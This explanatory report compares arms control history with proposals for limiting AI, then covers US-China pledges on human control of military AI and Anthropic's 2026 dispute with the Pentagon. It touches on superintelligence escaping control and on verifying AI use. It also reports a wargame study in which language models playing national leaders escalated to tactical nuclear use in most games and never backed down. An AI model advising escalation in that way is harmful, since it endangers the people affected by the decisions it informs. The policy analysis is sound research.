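Leaders still affirm the norm in public. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". According to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, the statement helped prepare the ground for later treaties. Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin repeated it in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026.

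The nuclear taboo forbids the use of the weapons but not their possession. The United States and Russia each keep roughly 4,000 warheads, according to estimates in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*, and the taboo has coexisted with these arsenals because a warhead in storage does little harm. An AI that escapes control might do harm without anyone deciding to use it. A comparable taboo for superintelligence would therefore have to forbid building it, which is much less visible than a nuclear explosion. It would also have to take hold without a disaster like Hiroshima to demonstrate the danger.

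### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states could rise sharply within a decade. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, offered countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear technology if they agreed not to acquire the weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check that nobody diverted material to weapons. The countries that already had the bomb undertook to negotiate an end to the arms race, but they have kept that promise much less well.

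Stafford and Trager (2022) point out in *The IAEA Solution* that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have. They think civilian nuclear assistance helped persuade Egypt and Ukraine to go without, though they also credit the protection some countries get from nuclear-armed allies. Some countries might have gone without anyway, so these numbers don't show how much the bargain of assistance for restraint achieved. Critics also argue that civilian assistance has spread knowledge useful for making bombs.

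Many governments let foreign inspectors into their nuclear plants. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) calls that degree of control by an international body unprecedented and attributes it to how seriously governments took the danger. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or more.

The treaty has not stopped every country determined to build nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined, built weapons and announced its withdrawal, which Finke notes the United Nations does not recognise as legitimate. Iraq was a member when it ran a secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors had mostly visited sites Iraq had declared, and Iraq did the secret work elsewhere.

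A treaty that stops most countries from acquiring a weapon is very useful when each additional arsenal adds to the danger, but it would be much less useful for an uncontrollable superintelligence, because a single release would be enough to cause disaster.

### The American and Russian limits

The superpowers agreed to their first arms limits in SALT I in 1972. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, and START I in 1991 made large cuts in their long-range forces. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and inspectors visited the bases.

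This system of treaties broke down over two decades. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences, and in 2019 it left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of breaking it. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that the parties also abandoned the treaties on Open Skies and on conventional forces in Europe. New START lasted longest. The COVID-19 pandemic halted its inspections in 2020, and the two sides never restarted them. Putin then suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), he said Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. Russia also stopped exchanging data, but both governments said they were keeping to the treaty's numerical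 limits.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that China's arsenal had grown from 200 warheads to over 600 since 2020. China refused, saying its arsenal was still much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

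Six months later no talks were under way, according to a source cited in *How the American "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good* (2026), from the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Trump, Xi and Putin then promised in Shenzhen to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date and did not mention a treaty to reduce arsenals, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds for expecting formal talks with the United States, with or without China, according to Kommersant's *Ryabkov* (2026). On 26 November Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said in Bashinform's *Ushakov* (2026) that the three countries had not yet planned any separate consultations on nuclear risks, though their diplomats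 would keep working on what the leaders had discussed.

In late 2026, no treaty limits the two largest nuclear arsenals, for the first time in more than half a century. Some older arrangements for avoiding misunderstandings survive, such as advance notice of missile launches. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that all three powers might voluntarily keep to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China could accept this fairly easily, but it would be restrained very little, since it is unlikely to reach 700 even if it loads every launcher it has.

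New START expired because of the war in Ukraine and the growth of China's arsenal, which the treaty did not cover, even though Russia and the United States still had the means to count missiles. An AI agreement between the United States and China could end for similar reasons if relations collapsed, for example over Taiwan, or if another country caught up.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

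The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States said it suspected a weapons accident, but it had no right to inspect the site, and the programme continued. A senior Soviet scientist who defected in 1989 revealed how large the programme was, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged its existence in 1992.

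The convention worked better with countries that had little interest in the weapons. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, when it already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. No government today admits to having biological weapons, which suggests that the norm has some effect. But the convention has no system for checking compliance, so it mostly restrains countries that would have gone without the weapons anyway.

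Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent much of the 1990s negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would probably miss violations and might expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and its drug companies.

### Enough openness, but not too much

The American objection of 2001 illustrates a problem that has prevented many other agreements. Arms races are expensive, and both sides could often save money by agreeing not to race. The usual explanation for why they don't agree is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. A state that intends to comply could let its rival inspect, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) asks why states seldom do.

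They imagine one state that could build a weapon and another that watches it. In each period, a secret programme succeeds with probability λ. If it does not succeed, the watcher detects it with probability τ. Success also comes to light, because a newly armed state wants its rival to know. The chance that the cheating becomes known in a given period is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ), and the cheat then loses the reward it was getting for compliance. Let *S* be the largest reward the watcher could afford to give, *G* the gain from having the weapon and *k* the cost of trying to build it. Leaving aside a small discount for delay, an agreement can deter cheating if

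[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Suppose that *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If a secret programme has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, the watcher needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting it. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It rises to 87.5 percent if the programme has a 20 percent chance of succeeding in each period, so fast secret programmes need much closer monitoring than slow ones.

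A state can sometimes use satellites and spies to check whether another is keeping an arms control agreement. Otherwise it needs inspections, and inspectors looking for one weapon may also learn other things, such as where the air defences are weak or how few shells are left. If they learn enough, the inspecting state may do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. The other state can foresee this and will refuse to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman call this limit on openness the security requirement.

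The two states can agree to a ban only if the detection rate needed to deter cheating is below the highest rate inspections can reach without revealing too much other information. If that limit is 60 percent, the states in the example can agree to ban the slow programme, which needs a detection rate of 33 percent, but not the fast one, which needs 87.5 percent. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the states could always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat, because they could add inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

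Iraq in the 1990s shows how much harm the problem can do. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, but he went on obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow him, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that hid his weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

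Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards, but not armies or air forces. Limits on those forces would have required inspections, which Britain opposed, partly because they would have shown France how poorly prepared Britain was to honour its guarantee against a German attack.

The INF negotiators found a way to verify compliance while limiting what inspectors could learn. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could lose track of them. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The treaty allowed narrower inspections, and American engineers devised a sensor for one missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

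These cases show that governments worried about exposing secrets, but not that they would have reached agreement without that worry. Some had other reasons to refuse. The theory is also better at explaining why agreements begin than why they end, since Russia and the United States kept saying they respected New START's caps for more than five years after inspections stopped. And it assumes that a state that detects cheating will respond. The United States noticed the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk and suspected cheating, but could not impose a penalty severe enough to stop the programme.

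### A missile silo and a data centre

Few weapons are easier to monitor than missile silos, which are large and immobile, take a long time to build and have no civilian use. Satellites can count them without anyone's permission and without revealing much that a rival would want to keep secret. This is why the superpowers could agree on SALT I without inspections, after failing to agree on a similar freeze in 1964, when satellites were less capable. Counting the warheads on each missile is harder, so New START required inspectors to visit the bases. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

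Coe and Vaynman's criteria apply reasonably well to data centres, although they do not discuss them. Satellite images can reveal a very large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a more powerful model, answering customers' questions or running climate simulations. If an agreement bans only some kinds of training, whoever monitors it has to know what the chips are doing, and the surest way to find out is to examine the code, the data or the model itself.

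That examination would expose much more than a silo inspection does. The same machines may hold a company's best algorithms, its customers' data and perhaps military work. An inspector who learns how the building's computers are defended also learns how to attack them. Someone with enough access to a data centre might also copy the model, which is most of what the race was about, whereas a silo inspector can't take the missile.

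By this test, an agreement that depends on what happens inside a data centre faces a severe trade-off. A limit on the number of advanced chips in each country would be easier to monitor, because counting chips reveals less than examining what they do. A device like the INF sensor might also help, if engineers could build one that reported only whether a training run had passed an agreed size, and if both governments trusted it. Coe and Vaynman suggest another possibility, a neutral monitor that reports only whether a state is complying. But both sides would have to believe that no spy service had infiltrated it, and Iraq had good reason to doubt that.

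### What carries over to AI

Like nuclear weapons, AI has few leading developers. Ferguson counts about five companies in the race, and at most a dozen. By Barrett's reasoning, that is few enough to keep the threat of retaliation credible.

The stakes of AI could also be as widely shared as those of nuclear war. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate limits on AI would see its dangers much as governments in the 1960s saw nuclear war, and expects them to accept more intrusion as a result. It isn't clear that governments see AI this way yet. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said only that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI.

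The most useful similarity between nuclear weapons and AI is that both depend on a scarce physical input. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, with a ban on turning it into bombs. The material comes slowly from a few large plants that are hard to disguise. Weapons work can be done quickly at any number of military bases, and the explosives tests it needs can pass for ordinary ones. So the material is much easier to control. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, since they come from a few factories that depend on a limited supply of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Research on algorithms is more like the weapons work.

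But chips have more civilian uses than plutonium. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the dilemma this creates for governments, which want to limit a technology's military uses without losing the valuable civilian ones. A crude solution is to ban both. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles between the world wars, which would have removed the need to tell trucks from troop carriers. No government would have accepted the loss of civilian vehicles. A ban on all very large AI training runs would be a milder version of the same idea. It would be easier to verify than a ban on only the dangerous runs, but everyone would give up more.

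Private ownership also complicates an agreement, because each government would have to bind its own firms before it could promise anything to the other. It makes inspection easier in one way, since a civilian company's site usually holds fewer military secrets than an army base. This advantage shrinks as the armed forces come to rely on the same companies.

Software differs from the older weapons most in how easy it is to copy. When the superpowers destroyed a missile under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch and confirm that it was gone, but a company that deletes a model can't prove that it kept no copy. Restraint is therefore easier to verify before a dangerous model exists than after. There may also be less time to respond to cheating. Battleships took years to build, whereas Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months.

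### Trading technology for restraint

Stafford and Trager propose adapting the NPT's bargain to AI. The leading country would share some of its discoveries with the country behind it, which in return would give up pursuing the most dangerous kind of system. Both would keep advancing without duplicating each other's research, and the follower would receive technology that the leader had already tested.

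Paying the follower to stop racing would work less well than sharing technology with it. If the leader paid a lump sum, the follower could take the money and keep racing. If the leader paid in yearly instalments, it would have a reason to stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch, and a follower that expected this would not sign. Shared technology gives the leader a reason to keep its word, because it keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the agreement. Stafford and Trager's model produces such agreements even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. The model assumes that research succeeds partly by luck and that some discoveries harm both sides.

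If everyday advances in AI are not worth much, a leader can persuade a rival to stay out of the race as long as the rival is far enough behind. If those advances are valuable and there is also a large prize for reaching the most powerful AI first, the rival has to be close enough to force the leader to bargain. In some conditions the gap must be neither too small nor too large. Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China, but nobody knows how to convert months into the model's units, so we can't use it to tell whether the two countries are in the right range today.

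The comparison with the NPT is weakest on what to share. Getting from a civilian reactor to a bomb takes further steps, which inspectors can watch. A general method for training better models may need no such steps, so sharing one for use in hospitals could help the follower build the system it had promised not to build. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader might share all its research up to a certain date. That would be simple to write into an agreement, but it would include anything the leader had already learned about building dangerous systems. A safer list would have to exclude those discoveries and still offer the follower enough to make staying out of the race worthwhile.

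## The United States and China on human control of military decisions

The United States and China have twice agreed that people should stay in charge of military AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written summaries of the meeting. In November 2026, according to the US Treasury secretary, Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", but neither government published this in writing. Both promises concern who gives the order, so a leader could keep them and still act on a mistake made by an AI system.

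### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems a state uses to detect a nuclear attack, decide how to respond and carry out the order. Much of it is secret, and it varies by country, but the American system follows the usual sequence.

The first step is detection, in which satellites pick up the heat of a missile launch and radars track the missile later in its flight. AI could help tell a launch from a fire or a reflection, and could search satellite images for mobile launchers.

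Officers then assess whether the attack is real by comparing the sensors with one another and with the political situation. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, none of which had detected anything. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. An AI that merged every sensor into one estimate would save officers time, but it could also hide the kind of disagreement that exposed the error in 1979.

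At the advice stage, senior officials and commanders tell the president what they know and go through options that planners have prepared in advance. A language model could summarise the intelligence, rank the options or predict how the enemy would respond to each.

Authorisation is the order to use nuclear weapons, the step that films usually give to a machine. An American president can give the order without anyone else's consent, after proving his identity with a code. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi Jinping, has this authority, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026).

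Finally, in execution, the military sends the coded order to submarine, bomber and missile crews, who check that it is genuine and carry it out. AI could route the message around damaged links, update targets or help steer the weapon. It could therefore take part in four of the five steps without anyone giving it the decision to launch.

### Deciding and approving

Official statements often promise to keep "a human in the loop", but that does not ensure that the human makes the decision. To decide, a person needs the evidence, time and authority to reach a different answer from the machine. Someone who sees only a recommendation and has a minute to accept it can do little more than approve it, even if they have the formal authority to reject it.

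During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot air defence system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had very little time, trusted the system and fired, killing both men on board. Humans were in the loop, but they had no good way to find out that the system was wrong.

Leaders facing a nuclear attack have a little longer, traditionally roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify the attack and weigh a response, according to AI Frontiers. It expects boost-glide weapons to cut this to less than ten minutes, because they manoeuvre on the way to their target and so evade sensors until late in their flight. That may overstate the loss for countries with warning satellites, which would still detect the launch. But officers would know less about where the weapon was going and have less time to find out.

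They also need time because even a very accurate warning system can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000. The system never misses an attack, and it gives a false alarm on only 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. When the alarm sounds, the probability that the attack is real is about

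0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.09,

or 9 percent. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack that day might be 1 in 1,000, the same alarm from the same machine would be real about 91 percent of the time. An officer who has heard only that the system is right on 99.99 percent of days will trust it far too much in the ordinary case. Engineers could build the background probability into the software, but they have no good way to estimate it, since two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war.

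How readily people defer to machine advice depends partly on what they know about machines. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI or a human. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much. This excess trust levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The experiment tested members of the public, so it can't show how often officers assessing a missile attack would defer to AI. But it suggests that a short introduction to an AI system could make its users too ready to trust it.

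### The nuclear promises

In 2022 the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. According to AI Frontiers, the defence authorisation act for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop. France and Britain have a similar policy. The UN General Assembly's resolution on nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes it as covering "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The most important word is "informing", which extends human control to warning and advice. The policy doesn't distinguish between a human making a decision and a human approving one.

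On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for care in developing military AI, as the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai reported in *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*. This was progress, because officials from the two countries apparently hadn't discussed nuclear decisions at their first formal talks on AI that May. But the statement covers only authorising a nuclear strike. Either country could let AI assess a warning and rank the responses without breaking it, provided that a person made the final choice.

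A year later Mexico proposed a UN resolution on the subject. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8 on 6 November 2025, and the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9 on 1 December, with 44 abstentions each time. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until the world gets rid of nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out AI systems that autonomously initiate decisions to use these weapons.

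Six nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three opponents were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so the other three, China, India and Pakistan, must have abstained.

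France and Britain thus voted against a demand close to their own policy. They may have objected to other parts of the resolution, which describes human control as a stopgap until disarmament and calls on governments to report on their most secret systems. Mennesson and Harjani link the votes to nuclear powers' long-standing concern about anyone regulating how they use their weapons. The United States explained only its vote against a companion resolution on military AI in general. Klare reports that it feared a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology, although it had voted for a similar resolution in 2024.

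Nuclear powers resist supervision by countries without nuclear weapons, but the votes don't show that these governments want machines to launch missiles. India abstained, yet Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds that India's 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament expresses the same belief that human judgment must stay at the core of nuclear decisions. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control at a UN conference in December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

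### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI. Bessent added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should be "launched without a human being involved".

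On this account, the understanding is much broader than the 2024 statement. It covers conventional war, where armed forces already rely heavily on AI, and could apply to a missile strike, a blockade or a large cyberattack.

It is also much vaguer. Bessent spoke first of any military decision and then only of major ones. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments must still decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. "Involved" is weaker than "control", and "decisions that SI makes" could describe a machine that decides while a person watches.

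The 2026 war between the United States and Iran shows how much the wording of the understanding matters. AI Frontiers reports that AI helped American and Israeli forces track and select targets, and that American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. That is about one every four minutes. Human control could mean that a commander approves each target, a daily list or the whole campaign. If the understanding only requires a person to launch the operation, AI could choose every target after that.

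Beijing's account is shorter. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two sides should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xinhua did not mention military decisions. *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that Xi had used almost the same words about human control at the White House on 24 September, the same day Trump ruled out negotiating limits on AI. The Chinese account therefore repeats an existing position and gives no sign of a new commitment.

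The American broadcaster VOA notes that the understanding on military decisions does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China may well accept Bessent's version, but if the two governments later disagree about what they promised, they will have no shared text to consult.

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a UN conference on autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to keep talking for up to two more years. *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (Africanews, 2026) reports that around 100 countries had backed regulation of weapons with little or no human oversight, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. The US opposition is compatible with what Bessent described, because a single drone that picks its own target is probably not a major military action, but it suggests that the United States means "major" to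 exclude a lot. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in September the US defence secretary had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

The table shows which steps of a nuclear decision each commitment places under human control, on a literal reading.

| Step | US, British and French policy | Biden and Xi, 2024 | UN resolution, 2025 | Shenzhen, as Bessent described it |
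|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Yes | No | Probably | Unclear |
| Assessment | Yes | No | Probably | Unclear |
| Advice | Yes | No | Only if the software is part of the command system | Unclear |
| Authorisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Execution | Yes | No | Yes | The launch, at least |

### Would any leader delegate a launch?

AI Frontiers argues that the 2024 promise was easy to make, because Biden and Xi would never have considered letting AI decide on a nuclear launch. It argues that politicians don't hand over the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to. An opponent might also fool the AI with false data. And a military has little use for AI's speed in choosing nuclear targets, since planners pick most of them long in advance. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese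 military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions.

A published list is unlikely to include a country's most secret project, but the general point is probably right. The Soviet Union came closest to an exception. In the 1980s it introduced Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but rejected it and left the last decision to a few officers in a bunker. The leaders feared they would not live to give the order, so they were willing to delegate it, but only to people. Weapons that shorten the warning time could revive that fear.

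If no leader would delegate a launch decision to AI, whatever the other side did, then the 2024 promise does not resolve a prisoner's dilemma, because each country would keep a human in charge for its own sake. The promise can still reassure a rival, and a later government would find it more embarrassing to change the policy quietly.

The reply to AI Frontiers is that a machine can do great harm before anyone decides whether to launch. AI Frontiers accepts much of this. It lists miscalculation and less time to decide, along with arms racing, as the ways AI makes nuclear war more likely. The General Assembly expressed similar concerns about misleading outputs and "shortened action and response windows". *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum on the nuclear ban treaty did too.

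The main disagreement is over whether leaders would defer to AI. AI Frontiers doubts that a leader would blindly follow a machine's advice against his own judgment. But a president who has just been woken has no judgment of his own about a radar track. He relies on officers, who may be relying on software, so a machine's error could reach him without anyone going against their own judgment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to depend on machine recommendations under the pressure of war unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans. The danger is plausible but poorly measured, and Liao said there are still no concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

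In a study published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave in a crisis by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. Each turn, a model signalled its intentions and then chose an action from a scale that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 percent of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon. Full strategic attacks were rare, but no model ever gave in to its opponent. GPT-5.2 tended to hold back in games without a deadline and escalated much further in games with one.

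With so few games, a different result in one would move the headline figure by about five percentage points. Developers have also released newer models since. A model that plays a leader in a game faces no real consequences, and a graduated list of military options may encourage it to escalate. AI Frontiers objects to such studies because no government would put a model in the leader's place. That is a fair objection to the headlines, but the games are still relevant to models used as advisers. They give officials a reason not to assume that a model would advise caution when time is short, though they can't show whether a human would take its advice.

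Governments are tempted to use AI to speed up the steps before a launch, though not to hand over the launch itself. Liao says China's military wants AI to accelerate its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries do. If one side can assess a threat and move its forces in minutes, the other has a reason to shorten its own deliberations, even if both would be safer taking an hour. The 2024 statement does not cover this race. The Shenzhen understanding might slow it if the two governments defined "involved" to include enough time to think.

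### Looking for software that should not be there

It is hard to verify whether a military uses AI in its command system, because satellites can photograph missile silos but not software. A warning on a screen could look the same whether it came from an AI or a team of analysts. Even if inspectors examined the computers, engineers could install different software the next day. The model might also be outside the command system, for example at an intelligence agency whose reports feed into it.

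Inspection would also create an extreme form of the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe between proving compliance and exposing secrets. A rival that learned how orders reach the missiles would know better how to block those orders, and might then find a first strike more attractive. No nuclear power is likely to take that risk. Even complete access to the code would not show whether officers make decisions or merely approve them, because that also depends on their training, workload and time.

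The proposed checks are therefore partial. The General Assembly asked nuclear-armed states to publish their policies and, where security allows, to tell other governments how they implement them. Legislators can hold officials to a published policy, though publication doesn't prove that the government follows it. For nuclear-adjacent systems and other high-risk uses, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review, audit logs and human-factors testing, which examines how people perform when working with a machine.

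A log could record what the AI displayed, when it did so and how long an officer took to respond. An exercise could include false alarms to test whether officers reject them. If officers accept 98% of the AI's correct assessments but also 90% of its false ones, they are approving almost everything, even if the manual requires human control. If they accept only 10% of the false ones, they are exercising some judgment. Governments could share the design of such a test without revealing much about their own systems.

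The results would be harder to share, because a rival would have to take them on trust and couldn't treat them as proof of compliance. These checks mostly protect a government from its own mistakes, but that helps other countries too, since a false alarm in one nuclear power endangers all of them.

AI Frontiers prefers to limit the weapons that shorten the time for a decision, starting with hypersonic missiles. Missiles are physical objects, so the parties could count at least some of them without opening their command systems. Taking existing missiles off high alert would also allow more time, and a country that can't launch within minutes has less reason to use software that puts time pressure on its officers. But this step would be difficult to verify on submarines, and a government that feared a surprise attack might refuse.

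## Anthropic's limits on military use of its models

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted Claude for every lawful use, and it responded by declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label normally used for firms tied to foreign adversaries. In August a federal court in California struck down one version of the label, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld another.

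### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Before the dispute, Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use, according to the German broadcaster DW.

The department's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic relied on the department to follow these limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery.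 The department did not treat the limits as a danger at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. On 9 January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

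Dario Amodei gave a different reason for each limit in his emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. An agency may lawfully buy location records, for instance, but it has never had enough staff to piece together the lives of millions of people from them, as a model could.

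### The ultimatum and the ban

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its contractors and other agencies. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since Hegseth would be treating the company as both dangerous and indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

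President Trump responded at 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

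The formal measures, which Hegseth signed on 3 March under two separate laws, were narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the department's letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. On 5 March the department gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Michael set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that it had asked for a role in approving operations, and that it had grown hostile in the press. Two days later he emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a new contract. In court the government stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. It argued instead that the company might tamper with the next version before delivering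 it.

### OpenAI's terms and Directive 3000.09

Hegseth had told Amodei that other vendors never raised such concerns. Hours after the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said it too had kept limits, barring mass domestic surveillance, the directing of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. But its contract allowed use for all lawful purposes, and the part OpenAI published ruled out independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

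How much that clause forbids depends on Directive 3000.09, the department's main policy on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It allows such weapons but requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the weapons pass realistic tests. Senior officials must normally approve a weapon before development and again before it enters service, though the deputy secretary can waive their review in an emergency.

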